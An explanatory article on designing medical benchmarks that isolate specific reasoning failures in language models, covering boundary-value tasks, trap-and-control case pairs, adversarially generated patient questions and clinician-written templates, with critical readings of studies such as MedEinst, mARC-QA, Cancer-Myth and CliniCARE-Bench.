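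None of the five starting benchmarks is specifically medical, and no clinicians took part in the checks. A medical version for health-record agents would have to verify its answers against the patient's record, because a web search cannot confirm a patient's potassium level. ProbeLLM accepts custom tools, so someone could add one for checking the record. The groups it finds would still be candidate weaknesses, and a test-maker would need to confirm them with repeated runs and controls.

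### Changing one thing and running again

A model can fail consistently, and with a clear trigger, even when its reasoning isn't the cause. To find the cause, the test-maker changes only one thing and reruns the tasks.

| Possible cause | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | State the rule in full | Specify what to do if a patient has no HbA1c result |
| Missing tool setting | Correct the search or add a tool | Sort results by date, as in ART |
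| Missing knowledge | Supply the fact | Give the formula or the treatment threshold |

If one of the changes makes the failure disappear, that change points to the cause. If the failure persists after all three, weak reasoning is the most likely explanation. The added text can supply knowledge, such as "Magnesium is low below 1.7," but it must not give away the answer, as "this patient's magnesium is not low" would.

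Wang, Xia and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in reverse. Their system for MedCalc-Bench looks up the formula and does the arithmetic in code, and answered 64.7% of questions correctly. Without the look-up, accuracy fell to 25.6%, and the formula was the first wrong step in 72% of failures, up from 21%. Without the code, accuracy fell to 53.1%, and arithmetic's share of first errors rose from 3% to 32%. Removing each aid increased errors at the step it supported, which is better evidence of cause than a lower score alone.

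### The open-book MedCalc-Bench experiment

The best model on a public Stanford leaderboard scored only 34.8% on MedCalc-Bench, which appeared to test clinical reasoning. Krohn-Grimberghe suspected that much of the difficulty lay in remembering formulas, which doctors don't do because they use calculators.

To test this, Krohn-Grimberghe gave two inexpensive models each calculator's specification, with its formula or scoring table, input definitions and expected units. A third version of the prompt added step-by-step guidance, including the rule about which visit to use.

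| Model | Questions | Original prompt | With specification | With specification and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

The paper's abstract summarises this as a rise from about 52% to 81–85%, but only GLM-4.6V started at about 52%. The specification cut that model's wrong answers by about three-fifths, from 529 to 204. GLM-4.7 started lower and improved even more. Adding guidance on how to proceed made almost no further difference.

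Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that MedCalc-Bench mainly measures formula recall and arithmetic. The result strongly supports the view that most of these failures were not failures of clinical reasoning, and the look-up experiment by Wang, Xia and colleagues also supports it. But "formula recall" doesn't cover everything that changed. Several scores have more than one valid version, such as MELD and MELD 3.0 for liver disease, so a model can remember a formula perfectly and still use a different version from the answer key. In that case, the specification clarifies which version to use. The open-book prompt in the paper's appendix also includes an instruction to list every extracted value with its unit, which the original prompt lacks, and some of the gain may come from that. A cleaner experiment would use the new format in both conditions and add only the formula to one of them.

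Both models could also run Python code, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes did so unprompted. That might explain why it beat the newer GLM-4.7 on the original prompt.

The remaining errors are a better target for a test of reasoning. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had one model write a program for each calculator and another extract the inputs from the note. The system reached 86.7% on a corrected version of the benchmark. Its remaining failures came mostly from misreading clinical details and from the benchmark's conventions for answers. The extraction model got 97.5% of inputs right, but a calculator needs about six on average. If the errors were independent, all six would be right only 0.975⁶ = 86% of the time. A failure-targeted set could supply the formula and the calculator,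 then concentrate on notes where an input is easy to misread, such as the one with two creatinine results.

### When a prompt can cure the failure

A failure that disappears with a better prompt may still be worth testing, depending on who would supply the fix in real use. A hospital can build a formula library or a default sort order into its software once, and every request will benefit. Testing an agent without them then reveals little about that hospital's system. A few tasks that target the failure are still useful for checking that an update has not removed the fix.

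A weakness is more worth testing when the fix depends on the user. A doctor who types a question into a general chatbot may not include the formula, and a wrong answer is worded as confidently as a right one. The original MedCalc-Bench prompt is fairly realistic for that use, even if it is a poor test of reasoning.

Some fixes work only if the user already knows about the problem. An instruction to ignore the outpatient creatinine would fix the worked example, but a user who had noticed both results would have little need for it. A fairer test uses a general instruction that a hospital could add to every request. Running the tasks with and without that instruction shows how serious the failure is and how much of it the hospital can prevent.

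## Designing tasks that isolate the weakness

After stating a failure mode as a falsifiable hypothesis, the test-maker writes tasks that an agent with the weakness will fail and an agent without it will pass. Ideally, the wrong answer also shows which mistake the agent made. Three designs are useful for this: data at the edge of a rule, a familiar situation with one fact that rules out the usual response, and pairs of nearly identical cases with different correct answers.

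### Data at the edge of a rule

The boundary-value method from software testing suits any medical rule that contains a number, such as a time window or a treatment threshold.

Suppose that at noon a doctor asks an agent for a patient's average glucose over the last 24 hours. The record contains four readings:

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Within 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday, 11:50 | 320 | No, by ten minutes |
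| Yesterday, 18:00 | 180 | Yes |
| Today, 01:00 | 210 | Yes |
| Today, 08:00 | 250 | Yes |

The correct average is (180 + 210 + 250) ÷ 3 = 213.3. An agent that also counts the 320 will report 960 ÷ 4 = 240, which reveals the boundary error.

Leaving out one of the three valid readings gives 195, 215 or 230. An answer of 250 is ambiguous, because the agent may have reported only the latest reading, or it may have counted the 320 and left out the 210. A test-maker should work out the likely wrong answers in advance and change the readings if two mistakes would give the same one.

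The grading rule can also let errors through. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, accepts decimal answers to MedCalc-Bench that are within 5% of the reference. Under that rule, any answer from 202.7 to 224.0 would pass here, including the 215 from an agent that missed a reading. Readings of 150, 180 and 310 would avoid the problem. They have the same average, and the boundary error still gives 240, but leaving out one reading gives 165, 230 or 245, all of which fail.

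A single task of this kind shows that the agent counted the wrong reading, but not why. The agent may have searched by calendar date and received everything from yesterday, or it may simply average the last four readings whatever their age. Moving the 320 reading separates these explanations:

| Age of the 320 reading | Correct average | Agent that searches by date only | Agent that averages the last four readings |
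|---|---|---|---|
| 23 hours 50 minutes | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 24 hours 10 minutes | 213.3 | 240 | 240 |
| 72 hours | 213.3 | 213.3 | 240 |

The version with the reading just inside the window also catches an agent that plays safe by ignoring anything near the limit.

Threshold tasks usually have a yes-or-no answer, which reveals less than an average does, so the test-maker needs to test several values around the limit. If the instruction is to give potassium when the level is below 3.5 mEq/L, an agent that treats "below" as "at or below" will be wrong at 3.5 but not at 3.4 or 3.6. An agent that uses 4.0 as its limit will be wrong at both 3.5 and 3.6. An agent that never orders anything will be wrong only at 3.4.

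The design works only if the instruction includes the limit and the answer depends on it. ART's retrieval tasks did not meet this requirement. A boundary error may make no difference to the patient, since averages of 213 and 240 are both high. Adding a rule to the instruction, such as calling the doctor if the average exceeds 225, means that an error between these two values would lead to the wrong action.

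### Familiar cues with a decisive exception

Many clinical mistakes don't involve a numerical limit. For example, a doctor or a model may recognise a common pattern and miss the one detail that makes it irrelevant. This resembles the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a practised method, as they did in Luchins's water-measuring puzzles.

In one practice puzzle, people had to measure 100 units using jars that held 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several puzzles with the same solution, they had to measure 25 units using jars that held 28, 76 and 3. The practised method gives 42 units, while the simpler method of filling the 28-unit jar and pouring off 3 gives the correct 25.

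Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to medicine in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. Their benchmark, mARC-QA, has 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It needs no practice round, because language models have already learned from medical texts which phrases usually go together. Each question uses at least one of three manipulations.

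One way to isolate a reasoning weakness is to combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. In the paper's main example, a patient who takes a blood thinner has become less alert. These facts would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for a CT scan, but this patient was born without a brain. The correct answer is to obtain more clinical information.

Another way to isolate the weakness is to withhold a fact that the doctor would need before acting and offer "seek additional information" as an option. The usual treatment or test then looks plausible, but nothing in the question justifies it yet.

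The remaining manipulation is to give a result near a familiar cut-off, then add context in which that cut-off doesn't apply. For example, an oxygen saturation of 90% is low for most people, but doctors often aim for 88–92% in patients with severe chronic lung disease. A model that applies the usual cut-off will recommend oxygen the patient doesn't need.

Some wrong answers were strange. When asked about an unreliable blood-pressure reading, OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring the pressure on the patient's forehead with a special cuff that it made up.

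Five physicians averaged 66% on mARC-QA. The best model in the original study, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. Newer models have closed that gap. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75% for Claude 4.1 Opus. It found no significant difference between the physicians and Claude 4.1 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 or Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning. The 95% confidence interval reported for Claude's score, 74% to 76%, mainly reflects variation between 15 runs on the same questions. If the 100 questions are treated as a sample from a larger set, the margin is about 8.5 percentage points either way.

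Weaker models still do badly on mARC-QA. The models that Warner and colleagues tested, many of them small, averaged 36.8%. Grok 4's score varied by 11 points when the researchers shuffled the answer options, but by only 2 when they reran the test with the options in the same order. So part of a mARC-QA score can depend on where the correct option appears, which has nothing to do with the Einstellung effect.

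mARC-QA has no matched controls. To make sure that wrong answers come from inflexible reasoning and not from missing knowledge, Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a majority of three physicians considered reasonable for a medical graduate. This is helpful but indirect evidence. A majority of the five physicians who took the test got 20 of the 100 questions wrong, so those questions either trap people as well or have debatable answers.

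Kim and colleagues argue against the second explanation. They would expect a flawed question to make the model waver, but DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of those 20 questions and consistently wrong on 40%. However, a model that consistently gives a good answer will also look consistently wrong if the answer key is mistaken. The researchers acknowledge that they have not formally established that their questions measure the Einstellung effect.

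A control for the blood-thinner question would be easy to write. It would describe an otherwise identical patient who has a brain. A model that orders the CT scan for both patients has ignored the decisive fact. A model that answers both questions incorrectly may have a different problem.

### Pairs of nearly identical cases

*MedEinst*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark of 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a trap case that differs from it in one decisive respect, which changes the correct diagnosis.

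One pair describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and a family history of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In the control case, the patient has also had a pneumothorax before, and the correct diagnosis is another one. The trap case replaces the patient's earlier pneumothorax with a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot that usually forms in the leg), which changes the correct diagnosis to pulmonary embolism (a clot that has travelled to the lungs). A baseline model diagnosed a pneumothorax in both cases.

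Chen, Zhu and colleagues constructed the pairs in four steps:

1. They started with 226,814 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated patients, and kept those in which the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor differed by less than 0.5 percentage points.
2. A language model turned each list of symptoms into a first-person account. This became the control case.
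3. A language model identified the details that favoured the correct diagnosis over its competitor, then replaced them with details typical of the competitor. It took these from the DDXPlus knowledge base so that it would not invent symptoms. The result became the trap case.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the trap case pointed to the competing diagnosis. The researchers kept the pair if at least two of the three agreed.

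A good control should be easy enough that a model with ordinary medical knowledge gets it right. The first step conflicts with this because the researchers deliberately chose cases where two diagnoses were almost equally likely. The patients are also synthetic, so the "correct" diagnosis is the disease that the DDXPlus program used to generate the symptoms. A model that names the other disease may have judged the case reasonably.

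Even the change in the example doesn't settle the diagnosis. A previous clot makes an embolism more likely but doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, and a doctor would order imaging before diagnosing either.

Four board-certified physicians audited a random sample of 1,500 pairs, or 27.9% of the benchmark. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each pair, including whether both cases were plausible, whether the diagnoses were appropriate and whether the edit was minimal. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that 96.1% of the pairs were valid and that the physicians agreed well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.79).

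This audit is much larger than ART's, but its figures are inconsistent. The paper defines a valid pair as one that passes all seven checks, but one check had a pass rate of only 94.3%, so no more than 94.3% of the audited pairs can be valid. The researchers revised or removed the faulty pairs they found, but no physician examined the remaining 3,883. At an error rate of 3.9% to 5.7%, roughly 150 to 220 of those would be faulty. The audit also doesn't settle the problem of near ties, because a diagnosis can be appropriate without being the only appropriate one.

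### The bias trap rate

The main score in MedEinst is the bias trap rate. It counts how often a model that solved the control case gives the same diagnosis for the trap case:

bias trap rate = pairs with the control right and the control's diagnosis repeated on the trap ÷ pairs with the control right

Suppose a model attempts 100 pairs and gets 50 controls right. On the matching 50 traps, it gives the new correct diagnosis 15 times, repeats the old one 25 times and names a third disease 10 times. Its bias trap rate is 25 ÷ 50 = 50%. Its robust accuracy, the share of all pairs in which it gets both cases right, is 15 ÷ 100 = 15%.

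Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested ten general models, five medical models and two systems in which several copies of a model work together. The bias trap rate ranged from 36.7% to 66.1%, and robust accuracy from 1.2% to 15.8%. The table shows eight of the 17.

| System | Controls right | Bias trap rate | Both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 11.0% |
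| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 47.1% | 12.5% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 66.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 11.9% |
| MDAgent (multi-agent, using Qwen3-32B) | 29.7% | 40.3% | 10.3% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 36.7% | 3.2% |

The bias trap rate is misleading without the other two columns. Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate of the 17 models but is one of the worst at diagnosis. When it got a control right and the trap wrong, it usually named a third disease, which doesn't count toward the rate. GPT-5 has a higher bias trap rate but solves almost five times as many pairs.

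Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger expectations and so fall for traps more easily. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The researchers found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness, and a fairly small medical model had the worst bias trap rate.

Results from newer models suggest the opposite. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, birth and childhood illness. Three clinicians wrote the cases by hand, changing as few details as possible within each pair, such as a symptom, a risk factor or the timing.

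| Model | First case right | Second case wrong after the first was right | Both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |

Adewuyi and colleagues also call their middle column the bias trap rate, but they count any wrong answer on the second case, including a third disease. By their formula, the model in the 100-pair example would score 35 ÷ 50 = 70% instead of 50%, and GPT-5's MedEinst result would rise from 52% to about 71%. Even though their formula counts more errors, the two strongest models in MamaBench have much lower rates than GPT-5 has in MedEinst. Those models are newer, but the improvement may also be partly due to clearer questions, since the clinicians did not select for near ties.

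### Separating a reasoning error from ignorance

If a model misses the embolism in the trap case, it may have ignored the previous clot, or it may not know much about chest disease. A benchmark with only trap cases would record the same wrong answer for both.

MamaBench's detailed results for one set-up, GPT-4o with five reference passages for each case, show how much difference the control makes:

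| | Second case right | Second case wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First case right | 94 pairs | 61 pairs |
| First case wrong | 36 pairs | 26 pairs |

On the second cases alone, the model gave 130 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, a 60% success rate. But in 26 of the 87 failures (30%), the model had also failed to diagnose the original case, so these failures are poor evidence that it fell for the trap. The model also got 36 second cases right after failing the original, so the 60% rate overstates how well it tells the two apart. It got both cases right in only 43% of pairs.

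A correct answer on the control case shows that the model can recognise a pneumothorax, but not that it can recognise a pulmonary embolism or knows that a previous clot is a risk factor for one. Adding a separate, straightforward case of the second disease to each pair would test this knowledge, but MedEinst and MamaBench don't include one.

The model's written reasoning can also provide some evidence. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors on MedEinst, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive detail. In others, it mentioned the detail but didn't analyse it enough, or explained it away to keep the original diagnosis. GPT-5 itself classified these errors, though human experts checked part of the classification. This evidence cannot replace the extra case, because a model that never mentions the clot may have overlooked it or lacked the knowledge that it mattered.

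Boundary-value tasks need less help of this kind, because an agent that answers 240 in the glucose example has clearly found the readings and can calculate an average. The familiar-cue questions in mARC-QA need the most, because a wrong choice may come from inflexible reasoning, a gap in knowledge or a misunderstanding of an odd question.

### Why traps need ordinary cases beside them

A benchmark made only of trap questions can also reward a model for always choosing the unusual answer. If that answer is correct in all 100 questions, the model will score 100%. It would still be dangerous in a hospital, where most patients who take blood thinners and become less alert may need an urgent brain scan.

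The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option in 68 medical questions with "None of the other answers". A program that always picked that option would get every altered question right and every original one wrong, so accuracy on the altered questions alone could be misleading. The researchers used both versions and measured the drop in accuracy, which was 36.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 26.5 for Claude 3.5 and 8.8 for DeepSeek-R1.

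mARC-QA is more exposed. The option to seek more information appears in 53 of its 100 questions, and Kim and colleagues don't report how often it is correct. If it were correct in 45 of them, a model could choose it whenever it appeared, guess among five options on the rest, and score about 54%. That would beat every model in the original study.

Models need to change their answers when the evidence changes, but not otherwise. *ROUNDS* (2026), which examines how models respond to other clinicians' opinions, applies the same standard: a model should use advice to correct its errors but keep a correct diagnosis when the advice is misleading. A benchmark can test for this by including harmless changes, which alter a detail but not the correct answer.

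Test-makers sometimes produce harmless changes, which leave the correct answer the same, by accident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of small edits to medical questions, counts an edit as valid only if it is plausible, is limited in scope and moves the answer to a chosen target. In one rejected example, a model changed the patient's demographic details, but the answer stayed the same. That edit fails as a test of whether a model notices a change that matters, but it would make a good harmless change if a clinician confirms that the answer should stay the same.

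For the chest-pain example, a full set would contain four cases:

| Case | Patient's history | Family history | Correct diagnosis | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | The model cannot diagnose the original case |
| Trap | Deep vein thrombosis | Pneumothorax | Pulmonary embolism | The model ignored the decisive change, if the other three answers are right |
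| Plain second disease | Deep vein thrombosis, with a newly swollen calf | None | Pulmonary embolism | The model does not recognise an embolism |
| Harmless change | Pneumothorax, in a patient aged 23 instead of 22 | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | The model reacts to changes that don't matter |

The model should see each case in a separate session, because the decisive difference is obvious when the control and the trap appear side by side. A set of four cases takes more work to write and review than a single trap, so a test-maker with a fixed budget can write fewer traps, but thirty complete sets are still better evidence of a particular weakness than 120 traps whose failures could have several causes.

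## Drafting tasks with a language model

A clinician might spend an hour writing one set of four chest-pain cases, and a benchmark needs dozens of such sets. A test-maker can have a language model write most of them. The test-maker first has to decide how much this drafting model may invent, because every invented detail adds variety but also needs checking.

| What the drafting model writes | Example | Gain in variety | Risk to accuracy |
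|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of an instruction | ART | New phrasings, each with a different patient | The new wording may change what the agent has to do |
| One substituted finding | MedEinst | A second case with a different answer | The finding may clash with the rest of the case or leave the diagnosis open |
| A whole patient question | Cancer-Myth | New patients, worries and misunderstandings | The trap may be missing, or the answer wrong |

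In ART, the drafting model wrote only the instruction, so the audit program could compare every laboratory value with the patient's record. When one finding is substituted, as in MedEinst's trap cases, a reviewer can concentrate on that change. A wholly invented question has no patient record to compare it with, so a clinician has to check all of it, including the answer.

Whether to draft new material with a language model should depend on what triggers the failure. An error at a 24-hour boundary depends on the times in the record, so inventing a new patient story adds risk and no benefit. But if a model tends to go along with patients' mistaken beliefs, the trigger is how people ask, so the test-maker needs many different questions.

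### The Cancer-Myth algorithm

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the drafting model the most freedom of the three. In its pilot study, three oncologists rated answers to 25 questions from cancer patients and relatives. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, while licensed social workers averaged 3.20. But the oncologists noticed that the models often failed to correct a false presupposition, a mistaken belief built into the question. For example, someone asks how an uncle with colorectal cancer can manage social situations with a permanent colostomy bag, although many patients never need a permanent one.

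The algorithm turns known myths into questions of this kind:

1. GPT-4o searches the web for myths about the treatment of 127 types of cancer. The result is a list of 994 myths, each with a factual correction and a source.
2. The researchers prepare six starting examples: two valid questions adapted from the pilot study, and four invalid ones with an explanation of what is wrong with each.
3. For each myth, a drafting model writes three patient questions, along with the false belief in each and the correction. Its prompt contains up to six hard examples, up to two easy ones and the four invalid ones.
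4. A target model, which the researchers call the responder, answers each question.
5. A verifier, GPT-4o, scores the answer. It gives −1 if the answer misses the false belief, 0 if it shows some awareness but does not fully correct the belief, and 1 if it corrects it.
6. Questions that score −1 become candidates for the benchmark and join the pool of hard examples. Those that score 1 join the easy examples, which show the drafting model what to avoid. The loop then moves on to the next myth.

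Adversarial filtering means keeping only the tasks that a target model gets wrong. Here, those tasks also guide the next drafts, so the drafting model has a growing set of examples that have worked.

Small details matter in the starting examples. In one of the original questions, a 90-year-old grandmother with advanced lymphoma "was told" that she would get no treatment. The oncologists found this ambiguous because she could have heard it from her own doctor, in which case the decision may have been sound. In the edited version, a 70-year-old mother has heard it from "her companions", so the belief is much easier to challenge. One invalid example ends with "Is it true?", which would prompt the model to doubt the belief.

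Zhu and colleagues ran the loop with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in turn. In each run, the same model wrote the questions and answered them.

The verifier, GPT-4o, was stricter than human annotators. In a check of 76 questions, it always agreed with them about whether an answer had fully corrected the belief, but it gave −1 to about two-thirds of the answers they scored 0. The loop therefore probably kept some questions that the target model had partly handled.

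### What the oncologists rejected

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Drafts that the target model failed | 1,692 |
| Sent to oncologists, after balancing the types of false belief | 888 |
| Accepted | 585 |
| Rejected because they contained no false belief | 150 |
| Rejected because the correction was unsound or missed the point | 153 |

Writing three questions for each of 994 myths produces 2,982 drafts per run. If every run covered the whole list, about 13% of Gemini's drafts, 14% of Claude's and 29% of GPT-4o's passed the filter. The oncologists then accepted 66% of the questions they reviewed.

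One rejected question came from a parent asking how to prepare a three-year-old with retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, for surgery to remove the eye. The drafting model labeled the question as containing a false belief that surgery was the only treatment. The oncologists saw no false belief, because the question implied that the family had already ruled out the alternatives and chosen surgery. A responder that simply helps the parent has answered well, but the verifier marks the answer as a failure. Because filtering keeps the tasks that responders fail, it concentrates faulty tasks like this one among those it keeps.

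A small pilot can make the yield look too high. In the first batch, 76 of 90 questions (84%) passed, but the final rate was 66%. A test-maker who wants 300 accepted questions would plan for about 355 reviews based on the first batch, but would need about 455 at the final rate.

Some accepted questions are also debatable. In one, a family chooses palliative care over aggressive treatment for a sister's ovarian cancer "since there's not much that can be done". Two of three physicians did not think this clearly contained a false belief, but Zhu and colleagues argue for keeping such cases because a model should still explain the treatment options. Explaining them may be good advice for a chatbot, but keeping these questions makes the score harder to interpret, because a model can lose the point for missing a false belief that most of the reviewers did not clearly see.

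In another accepted question, a family plans regular skin checks for a brother with melanoma and asks how often he needs them. The correction is that melanoma can also develop in the eyes or internal organs. This is true and worth mentioning, but the family never denied it.

The researchers also tested whether the generated questions looked real. They showed ten language-technology researchers ten pairs of questions, each with one real and one generated. The participants picked the real one 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This result doesn't show whether an oncologist or a patient would find the questions natural.

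### Scores and transfer between models

The best model from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fully corrected 27.2% of the false beliefs, while GPT-4o fully corrected 5.8%. In the version of the paper that Zhu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 40.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.4% and GPT-5 42.1%. The newer models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

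All 17 models tested failed to fully correct the same 316 of the 585 questions. Some of these may be very hard, but a test-maker should check them for faults first.

Questions written against one model were not equally hard for the others. The questions written against Gemini 1.5 Pro were the hardest for every model tested. Gemini found the ones written against GPT-4o much easier, averaging 0.03 on the scale from −1 to 1, which means it fully corrected about as many false beliefs as it missed.

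Zhu and colleagues conclude that Gemini writes harder questions and is also more robust. Its robustness could explain much of the difficulty of its questions, because Gemini also answered the questions in its own run, and a stronger responder lets fewer easy ones through the filter. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have had Gemini write questions for GPT-4o to answer, and GPT-4o write questions for Gemini.

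The design also puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage. About half of the 1,692 drafts came from this design, and the researchers kept each of those because GPT-4o had failed it. GPT-4o's score of 5.8% therefore partly reflects how they chose the questions.

### A control set made from rejected drafts

The 150 questions without a false belief became a control set called Cancer-Myth-NFP, for "no false presupposition". It shows whether a model that challenges more false beliefs has become better at recognising them or just challenges more questions in general, including those without one.

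Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies. They used GEPA, an automatic method for improving prompts, to find a suitable warning about false beliefs, and they added a monitoring agent to the multi-agent system MDAgents.

| System | False beliefs corrected | Control questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with GEPA prompt | 68% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 96% |
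| Gemini 2.5 Pro with GEPA prompt | 88% | 68% |
| MDAgents, using GPT-4o | 2% | 90% |
| MDAgents with a monitoring agent | 81% | 35% |

The monitoring agent made the system find false beliefs in 65% of the questions that had none. Without the control set, this problem would have been missed and the agent would have looked very successful. The GEPA prompt did less damage, but it also lowered both models' scores on five other medical benchmarks. Gemini's score on MedQA, a set of exam questions, fell from 92% to 85%.

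The paper's abstract reports 80% on the main set and false alarms on 41% of the controls, but these results come from different systems. GPT-4o raised the false alarms on 41% of the controls and reached only 68% on the main set. Its starting score is 12% in this experiment but 5.8% in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The control scores without a remedy are also somewhat inflated. The filter kept a control question only if a target model had answered it without objecting to anything, which was the right response, so GPT-4o had already passed many of these questions once.

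Reusing rejected drafts takes almost no extra work, but the controls do not match the questions in the main set one for one. They can reveal excessive suspicion, but not whether a model could have stated the fact it left out. The direct questions that Zhu and colleagues banned from the main set would test that. If a model correctly answers "Do all patients with colorectal cancer need a permanent colostomy bag?" but then advises a patient who may never need one on living with it, the error is not due to missing knowledge.

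### Expert-written templates

A test-maker can also get many tasks without letting a language model invent anything. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 scenarios that clinicians wrote, each of which went through two further clinician reviews. The researchers got variety by applying each scenario to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of real, anonymised hospital records, which gave 750 cases.

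A scenario contains a question with blanks for the patient and hospital stay. It also contains the rules for answering the question and a list of the evidence an agent must find. The agent must choose one of four verdicts: yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". A separate list gives required steps and prohibited shortcuts.

One scenario is about patients in intensive care who had a CT scan. The agent has to decide whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. The answer is yes if creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL above its earlier level, or to at least 1.5 times that level. These invented patients show how one template leads to different answers:

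| Creatinine before the scan (mg/dL) | Within 48 hours after it | Other information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 1.4 | None | Yes |
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 1.2 | None | No |
| 1.0 | 1.1 only | None | Lack of data, because a later peak is possible |
| 6.0 | 5.1 and 6.4 | Long-term dialysis | Medically ambiguous, because the thresholds do not apply |

Real records also contain traps that no one had to invent. In one case, a patient had cirrhosis, confusion caused by liver disease, and fluid in the abdomen. The hospital had never tested the fluid, so the record could not show whether it was infected, and the correct verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no anyway. Seven of them ruled out an infection without any test result, which was one of the prohibited shortcuts.

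A mistake in a template can affect all 30 of its cases, rather than the single task spoiled by a mistake in a freely drafted question. The kidney scenario seems to contain such a mistake. Under the rules in the paper's main text, a patient with stage 4 chronic kidney disease, a stable earlier level and no rise after the scan fits none of the four verdicts. The rule for "no" excludes patients at that stage, and neither indeterminate verdict covers them.

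Templates also don't remove the work of answering each case. Three language models applied the clinicians' rules to all 750 cases, and the majority verdict became the answer. The models agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. They gave three different verdicts on the other 11, so clinicians decided those. When clinicians checked a sample, the majority verdict matched theirs in 64 of 70 cases (91%).

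| System | Correct verdict | Correct without a prohibited shortcut | Yes or no given when the record could not settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% |

All 16 systems were more likely to give a definite verdict when they should have withheld one than to withhold one when the record settled the question. This finding can help benchmark designers choose a weakness to target. The ranking of the top systems is less certain, because GPT-5.5 was one of the three models that set the answers, and it also judged whether systems had used prohibited shortcuts.

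Scores for individual scenarios are even less precise. With 30 cases, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and 14 of the 16 systems came first or tied for first on at least one scenario. The benchmark also contains only 25 differently worded questions. A test-maker who suspects that wording triggers a failure could have a drafting model rephrase the question without changing the clinicians' rules.

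### Typical faults in drafted cases

Medical teachers have more experience than benchmark makers with patient cases written by language models. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 studies in which language models wrote exam questions, patient cases or simulation scenarios for students. Experts often found these materials clinically accurate, especially for common conditions. Saad and colleagues, for example, found that 80% of items met their criteria for medical accuracy, which would leave one in five needing repair.

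The same faults recur across the studies, and some that a teacher could correct in class would ruin a failure-targeted task:

| Fault | Possible effect on a failure-targeted task |
|---|---|
| Implausible timeline of the illness | The trap disappears, or the answer key becomes wrong |
| Stereotyped patient | A model can guess the answer from the stereotype without using the decisive fact |
| Generic detail | The decisive fact stands out because it is the only specific one |
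| Missing history | More than one answer is defensible |
| Leading phrase | The question gives the trap away |
| Repetitive scenarios | Many tasks test the same thing |

A Cancer-Myth question shows why the timeline matters. A woman diagnosed with breast cancer five years ago, who then had six rounds of chemotherapy, asks when the "chemotherapy pain" in her knee will end. The long interval makes her explanation doubtful. If the drafting model had written "five weeks", chemotherapy would be a much more plausible cause, and the same answer key would penalise a sensible reply.

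Reviewers can miss such faults because the cases read well. In one of the studies, students' satisfaction with generated scenarios did not match experts' ratings of accuracy and safety. Zouakia and colleagues suggest that a realistic story may hide errors. They also found patients whose names did not fit their stated ethnic background. This mismatch is easier to spot than a wrong dose, but it suggests that the drafting model generated these details independently.

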